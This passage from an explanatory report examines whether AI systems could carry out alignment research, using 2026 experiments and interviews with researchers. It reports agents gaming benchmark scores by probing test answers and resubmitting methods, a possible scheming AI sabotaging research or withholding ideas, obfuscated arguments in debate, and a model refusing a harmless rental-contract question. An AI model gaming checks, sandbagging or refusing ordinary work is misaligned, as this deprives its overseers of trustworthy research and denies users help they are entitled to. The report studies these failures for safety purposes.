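3. If they could not build an aligned superintelligence on their own, they might still manage to build an alignment MVP, which could then help with the rest.

The route through an alignment MVP therefore works whenever the humans-only route does, and perhaps in other cases too. People would not have to hand over the work completely, since they could keep evaluating the research and step in when they found a problem. But this argument is only about what is possible in principle, and developers could still run out of time between building the alignment MVP and using it enough.

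In an interview with 80,000 Hours recorded in October 2025, Cotra described the approach as part of the stated safety plans of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. In her version, early systems help people to control and align the next generation, which helps with the generation after that. She compared this to the police adopting cars soon after cars had made some crimes easier, but added that nobody had to make that adjustment within 12 months.

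Some of this work had begun by late 2025. According to Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*, OpenAI and Anthropic were using language models to interpret other models' inner workings, monitor their reasoning and spot attempted misuse. Anthropic had also built agents to audit new models, though the agents had many limitations. The researchers Geoffrey Irving, Tomek Korbak and Benjamin Hilton distinguish four levels of automation. These examples all belong to the lowest, in which people write the procedure and AI does parts of the tasks.

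### What has to be true for the plan to work

The argument has five premises:

1. AI systems become very useful for safety research before any AI becomes uncontrollable.
2. The interval between these two events lasts at least several months, and people notice when it begins.
3. The systems are good at safety research, not only at making AI more capable.
4. People can rely on the work that the systems produce.
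5. Developers direct enough of the systems' labour to safety.

If all five are true, developers can complete far more alignment research before superintelligence than human researchers could. But Carlsmith accepts that this may not be enough, because alignment may be too hard for any amount of research at the level of top human experts.

Carlsmith argues that AI will probably become useful for alignment research before it becomes uncontrollable. An AI that escaped human control would eventually have to make sure that its successors shared its goals, so it would face the alignment problem itself. An AI capable of taking control could therefore probably do expert alignment research, and someone would probably have had access to such an AI for at least a short time before losing control. This argument gives no reason to think that the time would be long.

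The premise could fail if a specialised system became dangerous first. Cotra's interviewer, Rob Wiblin, imagined a model extremely good at designing viruses arriving before any model that understands medicine and society well enough to plan a defence. Cotra agreed that AI might not help much in that case. She predicts that AI will help with defence and plans around that prediction, but she does not consider it guaranteed and thinks some protective work should start well in advance.

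Cotra thinks the plan works only if the period just before superintelligence would last at least six months or a year, even if nobody made a drastic effort to slow down. The plan fails if AI passes some threshold of generality and becomes superintelligent within days or weeks, because developers would probably not notice in time. Most of the estimates earlier in this report are longer than that, but very uncertain.

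People outside the leading company might also miss the start of a longer interval. Companies usually publish test results when they release a model, so a company that kept its best model for internal use could hide its progress. Cotra wants companies to report their highest internal scores every three months, whether or not they release anything. She would also like to know what share of a company's code changes are both written and reviewed by AI, because progress can become extremely fast only if people stop approving most of the work.

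She doubts that test scores alone would persuade anyone to sound the alarm. Models keep reaching the top of each test while still far from being able to take over the world, and researchers then write a harder one. A measured increase in the pace of discovery inside a company would be much clearer evidence, but it would come very late.

Cotra described an "unlucky ordering" of abilities. AI might become brilliant at a narrow part of AI research, such as making models learn from fewer examples, while remaining poor at everything else, including safety research. She compared such a system to AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes extremely well but has no broad awareness of the world. The company developing the narrow system would know that crunch time had begun, but it would have no AI that could help with safety. After six months or a year, the system might discover a training method that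 quickly produced a general superintelligence.

She has two reasons to hope for better luck. First, much safety research closely resembles ordinary machine learning research, and the safety researchers she knows already get large speedups from AI. Second, developers could use AI that is good at AI research to fill the gaps in its own abilities, for example by training a version that is better at defending against pathogens. This is partly why she focuses on crunch time, although she thinks people should use AI for safety as soon as it helps.

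An Anthropic demonstration from April 2026 gives Cotra some support. According to The Next Web, nine Claude agents worked on an open-ended safety problem by proposing hypotheses, running experiments and sharing their findings. They closed 97 percent of the performance gap the project targeted, while two human researchers closed 23 percent in a week. The agents worked 800 hours in total and used about $18,000 of computation, or $22.50 an hour. However, this problem had a numerical score. Cotra also expects AI to be less useful the further the work is from programming and machine learning, so policy design, negotiation and moral philosophy may benefit much less.

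*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) describes a plan that starts with building agents for experimental alignment work and confirming that they are not scheming (strategically pursuing a hidden objective). If that conclusion were wrong, the agents could sabotage the research or withhold their best ideas. Cotra pointed out that this danger extends beyond alignment research. A misaligned AI that might later want to threaten people with a biological weapon would have a reason to do poor work on defences against one.

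Supervising AI agents is a problem even if they are honest. Checking everything they do limits the pace of the research, but checking less may give them enough power to take over.

Cotra thinks the plan is most likely to fail because companies never redirect much of their AI labour from capabilities to safety. She thinks the AI is less likely to be too misaligned to help, since she is fairly optimistic that people can get useful work even from early systems they do not fully trust.

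Someone who gave each of the five premises an 80 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones were true, would give all five only a 33 percent chance. But the plan could fail and still be useful. Carlsmith notes that automated research well short of an alignment MVP could produce evidence that AI is dangerous, which might persuade companies and governments to slow down.

### How much labour would safety research get?

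Cotra imagined a company whose AI systems do as much work as 100,000 very capable people. Under pressure from competitors, the company might assign only 0.1 percent of that labour, the equivalent of 100 people, to safety. She added that this might still be more human labour than the company had put into safety before, though not much given how fast everything else would be moving.

Estimates of the current safety workforce are rough. Mint's March 2026 column *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* reports that the business intelligence firm Glass.ai searched public sources such as LinkedIn and found 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or about 3.4 percent. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic said the estimates were too low but gave no figures of their own. Across the field, including universities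 and non-profits, about 600 people worked full time on technical AI safety in 2025. The true number is probably higher, since many academics and Chinese researchers do such work without belonging to a recognised safety organisation.

The following table, which is an illustration and not Cotra's, compares three shares of the 100,000 human-equivalents with a workforce of 600:

| Share given to safety | Human-equivalents | Time the 600 people would need for the same hours of work | Progress in one year, at the 2025 pace |
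|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 100 | 2 months | 1.1 years |
| 10% | 10,000 | 17 years | 5.6 years |
| 50% | 50,000 | 83 years | 14 years |

The last column includes the 600 people and allows for duplicated work by setting λ to 0.6, Davidson and Houlden's median value. At that value, ten times as many researchers make progress about four times as fast. Davidson and Houlden chose it for research that makes AI more capable, and nobody knows whether it holds for alignment.

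If a company devoted only 0.1 percent of its AI labour to alignment research, a year of crunch time would add little to what people were already doing. Raising the share to 10 percent would make progress about five times as fast, while raising it further to 50 percent would multiply that speed by only about 2.5. A company unwilling to give up half of its AI labour could therefore still do a great deal of good with a tenth.

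The table is too optimistic if some of the work has to happen in sequence. Suppose researchers want to know whether a training method keeps a model honest. They train the model for six weeks and watch how it behaves for another four, then use the results to improve the method and start again. Five rounds take 50 weeks. With 50,000 workers instead of 100, they could test many more methods in each round and analyse the results faster, but they still could not begin the second round before they had the results of the first. Finding out how a model behaves after eight months of use would also still take at least eight months.

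Cotra's chain of generations has the same limitation, because each generation has to exist before it can help align the next. A shortage of computing power for experiments could also hold back safety research, as it could hold back capabilities research.

### A strong feedback loop leaves less time

The strong feedback loop that makes Cotra's lower threshold important also leaves less time to use the automated researchers for safety. Suppose making superintelligence safe requires as much progress as the 2025 workforce would make in ten years. At the rates in the table, a company that gave 10 percent of its AI labour to safety would need about 21 months, and one that gave 50 percent would need a little over eight. If the feedback loop is weak and superintelligence arrives after two years, either share is enough. If it arrives after one year, only 50 percent is enough. If the loop is so strong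 that superintelligence arrives within six months, neither share is enough.

A weak loop makes the plan much easier to carry out but less necessary, because people would have more time to do the research themselves with ordinary AI assistance. The plan is most valuable when AI improves too fast for human researchers to keep up but slowly enough for automated researchers to finish.

This tension is weaker if safety research speeds up too. If a company gives a fixed share of its AI labour to safety, better software that doubles its AI labour also doubles its safety labour. A faster loop then need not reduce the amount of safety labour for each improvement in capability. It does leave less time for slow processes such as long experiments, human review and negotiations between governments. A strong loop is therefore most dangerous if alignment depends on slow experiments or on people understanding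 the results, and less dangerous if it mostly depends on having enough good ideas.

Anthropic has described a scenario of full recursive self-improvement in which only computing power limits the pace of progress. The Decoder quotes it as saying that whether anyone could solve the alignment problem in that case is "something we are least certain about". Anthropic also warned that rare cases of misalignment could compound.

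### What have companies committed to?

Cotra told 80,000 Hours in 2025 that companies made no real quantitative claims about how much of their AI or human labour would go to safety once AI was accelerating AI research. OpenAI's 20 percent pledge came closest, but it was about computing power and did not mention that period.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, reports how the company divides its computing power. According to Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, about 6 percent of the computing power for AI research went to safety in a sample week in July. For research that AI itself carried out, the share was 12 percent. Anthropic called the figures conservative because it classified work as capability work when it helped safety and capability equally.

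Twelve percent is 120 times the share in Cotra's example. It does not refute her prediction, though, because she was describing a company under intense pressure during an intelligence explosion, while Anthropic measured a single week when no such explosion was under way. Reporting the figure also does not commit Anthropic to maintaining it. Anthropic expects its numbers to change if companies coordinate to slow development.

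It is also unclear how much of this was alignment research. Soni calls it safety work, while Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, calls it safety monitoring. Monitoring today's agents is necessary, but it may contribute little to aligning a much more capable successor. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time in August. If they were divided like the computing power, about 3,600 would have been working on safety, but one agent does not equal one human researcher.

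None of these companies appears to have promised a minimum share of AI labour for safety during crunch time, and one that did could later withdraw the promise. A July report by the non-profit Future of Life Institute, covered in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), found that the largest AI companies had weakened key safety commitments as their models became more powerful. Anthropic received the highest grade, a C+.

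Cotra would like companies to gradually increase the share of their AI labour that goes to safety as AI improves, because large organisations are bad at sudden changes. A company that already gives 10 percent has the staff, tools and projects to use 20 percent, while one that gives 0.1 percent might spend much of a 12-month interval deciding what to do.

Wiblin suggested that companies could sign a contract to devote half their computing power to safety, so that none would fall behind the others. Cotra thought this would probably run into serious antitrust problems. A law might avoid those, but it would have to define safety research, and inspectors would have to judge whether each team was really doing it. Research into why a model ignores instructions, for example, could make the model both safer and more useful. Cotra thought such a law would need regulators with much more technical expertise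 than governments now have.

Foundations could also pay for AI systems to do safety work, so the amount done need not depend entirely on AI companies' choices. But a company with a large lead might refuse to sell access to its best models, or charge far more than a foundation could afford.

### Why Cotra also wants to slow down

Cotra hopes that the world will both use AI for safety and slow down. She told 80,000 Hours that 12 months would not be enough to get everything in order. If there were clear signs that a one-year transition was about to begin, she would want it to take 10 or 20 years instead.

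She thinks of a pause as a matter of degree, because companies could put anywhere from nearly all to none of their AI labour into making better AI. The plan also gives people a way to use a pause, because AI systems that are useful but still controllable could do protective work during it.

For this reason she might not stop at the earliest opportunity. She thinks it could be worth developing slightly more advanced AI first, if it would be much better at defending against pathogens and still not be dangerous. She would also rather move forward slowly than stop for ten years and restart at full speed, because a sudden restart could bring a large jump in ability.

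Davidson and Houlden's median values give a rough idea of how much time a company would gain by moving resources to safety. Suppose that AI would otherwise go from research automation to superintelligence in 12 months:

| What the company moves from capability to safety | Length of the interval |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 12 months |
| Half of its AI labour | about 15 months |
| Half of its AI labour and half of its experiments | about 18 months |
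| 98% of both | about 10 years |

Moving half of the labour to safety slows the company only a little, because many AI researchers would otherwise have duplicated one another's work or waited for experiments. A large safety effort is therefore more practical than it sounds, but it also gains only a few months. To stretch one year to ten, as Cotra would like, a company would have to stop nearly all its capability work. Its competitors would have to do the same, or one of them would build the most capable AI.

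Carlsmith also thinks that restraint remains extremely important even if AI can do alignment research. He considers it very dangerous to rush through a huge amount of this research in the middle of an intelligence explosion. Automation appeals to him mainly because it reduces how much delay is needed, and he doubts that the world could sustain a long global pause. He recognises that the plan could make people complacent or distract them from restraint. A company could cite future help from AI to justify continuing at full speed, then use that AI mainly to stay ahead.

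In July 2026, employees of AI companies asked the US government, in an open letter titled *Pacing the Frontier*, to help build a plan for slowing AI development (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, then proposed a form of pacing that closely resembles Cotra's partial pause. Governments would define when automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks. A company that crossed that threshold would have incentives to move resources from its riskiest research to work that makes further automation safer or spreads the benefits of existing AI.

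Fist and colleagues were not certain that the benefits of pacing would outweigh the drawbacks, partly because governments might regulate badly. They therefore recommended preparations that would be worthwhile even if automated research turned out to be harmless, such as giving governments more information about it and developing ways to verify international agreements. They thought that without such preparations, their preferred form of pacing would be impossible when it was needed.

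In September Amodei called for government regulation and a broader slowdown to gain an extra year or two. Ghaffary reports that President Trump dismissed fears about AI's risks as "a hoax" and rejected new rules. Altman and Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang argued that AI companies would pace development safely on their own. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg preferred to rely on independent evaluators and advisers.

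An extra year or two is much less than Cotra wants, but it would double or triple a 12-month interval. With 10 percent of the AI labour in her example, safety researchers could then make 11 to 17 years of progress at the 2025 pace, instead of less than six. They could also complete 10 or 15 rounds of the ten-week experiment instead of five.

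## How good is the alignment research that AI systems do, and can it be trusted?

Counting AI researchers as equivalent to human ones assumes that the AIs' research is as good, and that people can tell when it isn't. In experiments in 2026, AI agents found better ways to fix known faults in language models than experienced researchers had proposed, but experts rejected the papers that agents wrote on open-ended questions.

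### Ten faults in small language models

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, asked agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small language models:

| Alignment failure | What the model does |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's stated belief instead of keeping to the truth |
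| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request that the user has disguised |
| Prompt injection | Follows instructions hidden in the data it is processing |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful actions to gain an advantage it doesn't need |
| Deception | States something it knows to be false when under pressure |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that the source it was given does not support |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group influence what it writes |
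| Privacy violation | Reveals or acts on personal information when it should not |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know |

Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours, after four others had surveyed the existing research. Each of the five repeated the same cycle:

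1. It read the survey and the other agents' results, searched the web, and chose a promising training method.
2. It wrote a short paper describing the method before it had any results, so that it could not make up a justification afterwards.
3. Monitors compared the code with the paper and checked it against the rules. The agents could not train on test questions or copy the answers of a stronger model.
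4. The agent trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip.
5. A separate program scored the trained model, and the result went onto a shared leaderboard.

For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues calculated how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score the method had closed:

share closed = (new score − old score) ÷ (perfect score − old score)

A method that raises a model's score from 60 to 80 percent closes half of the gap to 100 percent. Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and the agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the shares of the gap closed. If a method closes 80 percent of the gap on two benchmarks and 10 percent on a third, the ordinary average is 57 percent but the geometric mean is 40. A method that makes no progress on one benchmark scores zero overall, so an agent could not succeed by doing well on only some benchmarks. Chen and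 colleagues also disqualified any method that clearly made the model worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

The researchers kept one further benchmark for each failure hidden from the agents. For all ten failures, the top method on the leaderboard beat the untrained model on it. The methods the researchers selected for further testing also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. Those methods nearly always helped in Petri, a tool that tests a model in simulated conversations designed to bring out bad behaviour. But when agents worked towards a single benchmark instead of several, the methods they found did not carry over to other tests.

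### The comparison with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 AI safety researchers. The researchers had worked in the field for an average of two and a half years, and each had written a paper about at least one of the failures. They had up to eight hours to develop each idea, and the ideas covered seven of the ten failures. Chen and colleagues then implemented the ideas and scored them the same way as the agents' methods.

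The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, overtaking it after an average of 6.4 hours. According to Anthropic, the agents closed 85 percent of the gap for deception, while the human researchers closed 20 percent. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both improved the model's behaviour and preserved its general abilities.

Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct contest. The researchers each submitted one idea and could not revise it after seeing how it performed, while the agents learned from every result and tried about 150 methods for each failure. Choosing the best of 150 results also exaggerates how good that method is, because some of the highest scores are partly luck. If 150 methods were equally good and random error typically moved each score by two points, the best would probably appear about five points better than it was. Luck of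 that size cannot explain the difference between 85 and 20 percent, but the agents' chance to keep trying might. The researchers were also volunteers, and may not have been the strongest in the field.

The comparison does show that agents can search cheaply. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while Chen and colleagues paid the researchers $150 an hour. At those rates, five agents working for the full 48 hours cost $960, less than the $1,200 for one researcher's eight hours. These figures leave out the chips for training the small models and the work people had to do first to choose and validate the benchmarks.

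Human ideas did not help the agents much either. In 30 further runs, agents that started from a human idea did about as well as agents that chose their own direction in 30 other runs. Both groups had read the same published research, so the agents were still building on human work, and they rarely departed far from it. For sycophancy, 98 percent of their methods followed the same basic approach, from a well-known earlier paper.

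One small study came closer to what AI companies would need in crunch time, when AI systems would help to align their successors. Chen and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 5 to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, Sonnet had raised the early version's alignment score on a Petri audit to 65 percent, compared with 72 percent for the version that Anthropic released. The best attempt used about 2,400 training examples. However, the early version had already received some alignment training, and Sonnet had worked directly to raise the score on that audit. The audit also covered only the ten failures, so the result doesn't show that 2,400 examples could replace Anthropic's own alignment training.

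The version of the study on Anthropic's blog has a bolder title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, and states that "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human" decides whether a fix works. The other version calls the benchmarks pre-specified instead of "objective". The difference matters because people write the benchmarks, and a benchmark can measure the wrong thing.

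### An easily scored task and how agents cheated on it

Anthropic had tried similar experiments earlier in the year. In March, *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) introduced an agent that reduced sycophancy, political bias and some jailbreaks with little human help. In the April demonstration, nine Claude agents outperformed two human researchers on a problem called weak-to-strong supervision. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues) describes the problem as an imitation of a future in which people have to supervise AI smarter than they are. A small language model stands in for the people and a larger one for the smarter AI.

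In the main task, the large model had to learn which of two chatbot replies people prefer, but it could learn only from the small model's often mistaken answers. The score is the share of the lost performance that a training method recovers:

gap recovered = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) ÷ (accuracy with correct answers − teacher's accuracy)

Suppose, for illustration, that the small model is right 60 percent of the time, and the large one would be right 80 percent of the time if it learned from correct answers. The two researchers spent seven days adjusting four published methods and recovered 0.23 of the gap, which in this example would give the large model an accuracy of 64.6 percent. The agents recovered 0.97 of it within five days, which would give 79.4 percent. Anyone can tell which result is better without understanding either method.

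The score does not show whether a method will work on other tasks or models. Wen and colleagues tried two of the agents' methods on mathematics and programming problems. One worked on both, and the other only on mathematics. They also tried one of the best methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system. It improved the result by half a point, which could easily have been chance. They suspected they had not adapted it well enough, but noted that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and data they worked with.

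The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. On the mathematics task, one noticed that the most common answer to a question was usually correct, so it could ignore the weak teacher. Agents worked out the correct answers to some test questions by changing one answer at a time and checking whether the total score rose. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and limiting the number of submissions stopped them only when the limit was very strict.

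Chen and colleagues had better defences, and their monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 percent. In 26 of the 39, an agent resubmitted the same method to try for a higher score by chance. In others, an agent imitated the test's format in its training data or disguised a forbidden plan. Only one cheating attempt reached the top three on its leaderboard. The monitor may have missed other cheating, though, and Chen and colleagues note that these agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

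### Two papers that experts rejected

Much research is open-ended, with no score that an AI system can work to raise. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, they gave agents six days, $3,000 of model use and chips for experiments to find an answer and write a paper. The researchers who had spent months on the same questions then graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would.

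One question, from researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, was about the personas that language models adopt and how well developers can control them. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables of data is receiving data unlike what it was built for. The reviewers gave the paper on the first question 2 out of 6 and the paper on the second 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

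The agents overcame every technical obstacle themselves except one software bug. They repaired faulty rented machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. Nine of the eleven people whom Kirgis and colleagues had asked for predictions beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not fix.

The agents started well, with ideas that resembled the human researchers' early ones, but abandoned those ideas after small, weak tests. The agent working on personas had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent rejected six approaches in its first 14 hours, then spent the remaining days arguing that no good detector of the kind it had looked for could exist. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed its paper, called this conclusion "a huge leap" from a few failed attempts. Both agents finished with more than half of their model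 budget unspent.

This result also calls for caution. The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers, and they might have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues tested only two questions, and they disclose that some of the team are known for doubting that self-improving AI will soon become superintelligent. But they released the reviews for others to check and repeated the second experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software. That agent managed its budget differently, spending all $3,000 in just over two days, but it made many of the same mistakes.

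### What does a score add?

Chen and Kirgis both ran the agents in their main experiments on Claude Opus 4.8, so the choice of model cannot explain why one set of agents succeeded and the other failed. The most important difference is that Chen's agents could check each answer against a number.

A reliable score makes up for poor judgement. Suppose 2 percent of an agent's ideas are excellent. If it tries 150 of them, the chance that at least one is excellent is 95 percent, and the agent can use the score to find it. Without a score, the agent has to choose among the same ideas by judgement, and if its judgement is no better than chance, it will pick an excellent one 2 percent of the time.

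The tasks differed in other ways too. Chen's agents ran half-hour experiments on well-known problems, while those in the Kirgis study had to plan a single project over several days and keep track of their instructions, which they did badly. Better memory and planning could therefore improve open-ended research even if nobody finds a way to score it. Anthropic has since released more capable models, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test some of them.

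Written feedback did not replace the number. The agents in the Kirgis study could send drafts to several AI reviewers, which noticed many of the faults the human experts later criticised. But the AI reviewers listed serious faults alongside minor ones, and the agents responded mainly by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. The agents also gave too much weight to the most lenient reviewer.

Developers might eventually use feedback from AI reviewers to train better AI researchers. The experiment cannot show whether the reviewers are good enough for this, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have been right both times.

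### Judging the research and judging the researcher

The experts in the Kirgis study could easily tell that the agents' papers were bad, so the problem was that the agents could not do the research. If later systems produce work that looks good, judging it may become the harder problem.

In his essay on automating alignment research, Carlsmith divides research by how people evaluate it. In what he calls "number go up" research, they check whether a measurement improved. In normal science, they ask whether an experiment was well designed, whether a theory fits the data, and what it predicts. In conceptual research, they have no experiment or proof, so they can only think and argue. His examples of conceptual fields are philosophy, futurism and some political debate, where people have been much worse at reaching agreement.

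Alignment research includes all three kinds. Reducing sycophancy on a benchmark is an example of the first, and the two questions in the Kirgis study are examples of the second. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about the second because scientists have long experience judging such work and experiments on AI models run quickly. He worries most about the third, which includes new theories of how AI might fail and arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

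An evaluator can examine the research itself (the output) or the process that produced it. A reader of a physics textbook can judge the output by checking the equations, or the process by looking up the authors' reputations. People usually do both. In Carlsmith's example, a detective believes a suspect's alibi partly because it is detailed and consistent, and partly because she doubts that he could invent such a story. The same details would prove very little if the suspect were a superintelligence.

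For this reason, human experts who can judge one another's work may not be able to judge an AI's. They usually have good evidence that a colleague is trying to find the truth. An AI may have learned to produce whatever pleases the evaluator, and its paper might look exactly like an honest colleague's.

Human evaluation is also slow. Suppose 10,000 AI systems each write one paper a month, and an expert needs two days to review each paper properly. The reviews would take 20,000 working days a month. The roughly 600 people who worked full time on technical AI safety in 2025 could supply about 12,000, even if they did nothing else.

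### How far can AI help people to evaluate?

AI systems can do some of the evaluation, which alignment researchers call scalable oversight. Carlsmith describes several techniques. People can divide a difficult judgement into smaller ones and give some of them to AI. They can have two AI systems argue opposite sides while a person decides which side is right. They can also train AI to imitate careful human judgements, then use many copies of it in a larger evaluation.

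He does not know how far these techniques can go. He doubts that a large team of ordinary online workers could judge a new result in string theory, even if someone divided the task into small parts and AI systems debated it for them. At first, however, developers only need to recognise research as good as that of the best human experts, which should be considerably easier than evaluating superhuman research.

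Experiments with people have exposed a weakness in debate. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Geoffrey Irving described tests Beth Barnes ran at OpenAI, in which two people argued about a physics problem before a judge who did not know the answer. A dishonest debater could win by giving a long, complicated argument that contained a mistake somewhere. The honest debater suspected a mistake but could not find it, and the dishonest one could then ask why nobody could point to the error if the argument was wrong. Irving said researchers still have no good solution to this problem, which they call obfuscated arguments. The problem can occur even if the AI making the argument does not know where the mistake is.

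When people cannot judge an AI's research directly, they have to rely more on evidence about how the AI produced it. One approach is to study how the AI's behaviour carries over from work they can check to work they cannot. For example, they could train it on easy physics problems, test it on harder ones they can still check, and use the results to estimate how well it will do on problems they cannot check. Another approach is to inspect the model's reasoning and internal workings for signs of what it is trying to do. Strong enough tools of this kind could show that an AI was honestly doing its best, even if nobody could follow its research.

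### A conceptual task

It remains difficult to decide whether to trust an AI system's alignment research. In an invented example, an AI system at a company writes a 40-page argument that a new training method will keep the next model honest, even though that model will be more capable than anyone who supervises it. The company has to decide whether to build the model.

Reviewers can repeat the paper's experiments and check its mathematics. But its most important step is an inference from models that people can supervise to one that they can't. The argument is meant to help people decide whether to build that model, and nobody can test the inference until the model exists. Experts who disagree about the inference therefore can't settle the question by experiment before the decision is made.

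The company could ask three AI critics to look for mistakes. If each critic misses a fifth of serious flaws, and they miss them independently, fewer than one in a hundred will get past all three. But if the critics are copies of the same model, or were trained on similar data, they may miss the same flaws. In the worst case, a fifth of serious flaws will still get past all three.

Carlsmith suggests measuring how well such help works by planting subtle mistakes in conceptual arguments, finding people who miss them, and seeing whether those people do better with AI assistance. If assisted reviewers found 90 out of 100 planted mistakes, the company would have a good reason to use the assistance, but it would still know little about how well it catches mistakes that nobody understands well enough to plant.

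*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* focuses mainly on such mistakes. Even if no AI is malicious, research can appear convincing but contain errors that neither people nor AI systems notice, making a company confident in an unsafe model. This is more dangerous than finding no way to align the next model, since researchers would at least know about that failure.

Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that AI can reach expert level in all of alignment research without a major conceptual advance first. He proposes that developers start by automating experimental work, which people can check best, and use a very large amount of it to test debate, improve tools for inspecting models, and find out when AI judgements are reliable. They could then trust AI with more of the conceptual work. This order is sensible, but it takes time, and a company in a fast intelligence explosion might have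 to make its decision before the better tools were ready.

He is also somewhat reassured that companies will spend heavily on good evaluation, because they need it to automate other valuable work such as medical research. But they may concentrate on making AI more capable and turn to the other sciences too late to help with alignment. Mistakes in capabilities research are also easier to recover from, since a company can repeat a failed training run but may not get a second chance after trusting a faulty safety argument.

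### What if an AI system holds back?

All of this becomes harder if a misaligned system sabotages its research or withholds its best ideas. People can find bad work by checking the output, but they cannot directly see better work that the system chose not to do, and they might conclude that the problem was too difficult for the AI.

Success in other fields would also be less reassuring. If AI systems did excellent biology but mediocre alignment research, the reason could be that alignment is harder or that the systems treat the two fields differently. A system that treated them differently could also distort the evidence about how its behaviour carries over from easy work to difficult work.

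Carlsmith sees three broad ways forward. Such behaviour might not arise in the systems developers want to use, or developers might detect and prevent it. Failing that, they could try to get good research from systems they do not trust. He finds this last option quite frightening, and it would probably require strong methods for judging the output.

### Can people direct research that they cannot do?

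The alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that people who cannot do the research themselves cannot direct or judge it. A customer who knows nothing about plumbing can still see whether the tap works, but one who asks whether a building will survive a rare earthquake cannot wait and see. Without some knowledge of engineering, she may not know which questions to ask or which of two confident engineers to believe. If alignment is more like the second case, people who understand the problem are still needed even when a million AI systems are doing the research.

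The Kirgis study gives this argument some support. The people who recognised the worst faults in the agents' papers had spent months answering the same questions. The AI reviewers noticed many of the same faults but could not tell the agents which mattered most.

One reply is that checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. Wen and colleagues spent far less time understanding and verifying their agents' ideas than they would have needed to come up with them. Carlsmith argues that anyone who thinks human researchers could eventually solve alignment without AI already assumes that people can recognise a solution when they have one. But he notes that human researchers disagree about which existing alignment research is any good.

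In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, the agents did just as well without a human idea to start from, but people still directed the research by choosing which ten failures to study and how to measure them. Wen and colleagues expect human work to shift from proposing and running experiments to designing evaluations that agents can work on without cheating. Designing a good test for deception still requires someone to understand what deception in an AI would look like.

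Wentworth's argument is therefore strongest when applied to conceptual research and to companies without experienced alignment researchers. It is weaker against a plan in which the best human researchers supervise AI of about their own level, because those researchers could do the same work themselves, only more slowly. The argument becomes stronger again once the AI's work goes beyond what they could have done.

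### Irving's doubts about the companies' approach

Irving worries about what happens at that point. He was chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute and now holds that position at Resolution, a non-profit that works on aligning superintelligence. He told 80,000 Hours that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all use some mixture of training their models to have a good character, having models help supervise other models as they become more capable, and monitoring the models closely for bad behaviour. He said this "could work", but that nobody has a strong argument that it will.

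Irving's main reason is that he expects a "phase shift" when AI goes from human level to superintelligence. Until then, people can usually correct a model's mistakes, but afterwards they will depend on models to judge other models. None of the evidence collected so far comes from that situation. In 2022 Irving worked on Sparrow, a DeepMind model whose good behaviour on one kind of task did not carry over to another. It had learned to avoid racist statements when it answered factual questions, but when his team taught it to write poetry, it readily wrote racist poems.

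Irving's interviewer, Tom Reed, objected that Sparrow was a much weaker model and that more capable models should be better at applying a principle in new situations. Irving agreed that they probably are, but thought developers were relying on this too much. He had recently asked Anthropic's Claude Fable an ordinary question about his rental contract, and it had refused to answer, as if he were planning a cyberattack.

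The results with Sonnet 5 and with larger models modestly support Reed's side. Methods that agents developed on small models worked on models several times larger, and a slightly weaker model improved a stronger one. But people could still understand and check the behaviour of every model involved, so the experiments did not cross the boundary that concerns Irving.

Carlsmith's alignment MVP is also a partial answer, because it would give developers a great deal of expert help in preparing to cross the boundary. That help would improve their chances, but it would not supply the strong argument that Irving finds missing, because the AI systems doing the research, like human researchers, would have to predict the behaviour of systems more capable than themselves.

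Irving wants to supplement experiments on current models with small experiments that imitate particular problems of superintelligence, and with mathematical theory. For example, researchers could describe on paper a very capable AI whose knowledge consists of rules of thumb it cannot fully explain, then try to prove that a supervision method would still work on it. At present, he said, they cannot prove this for any method in use, even in a simplified setting.

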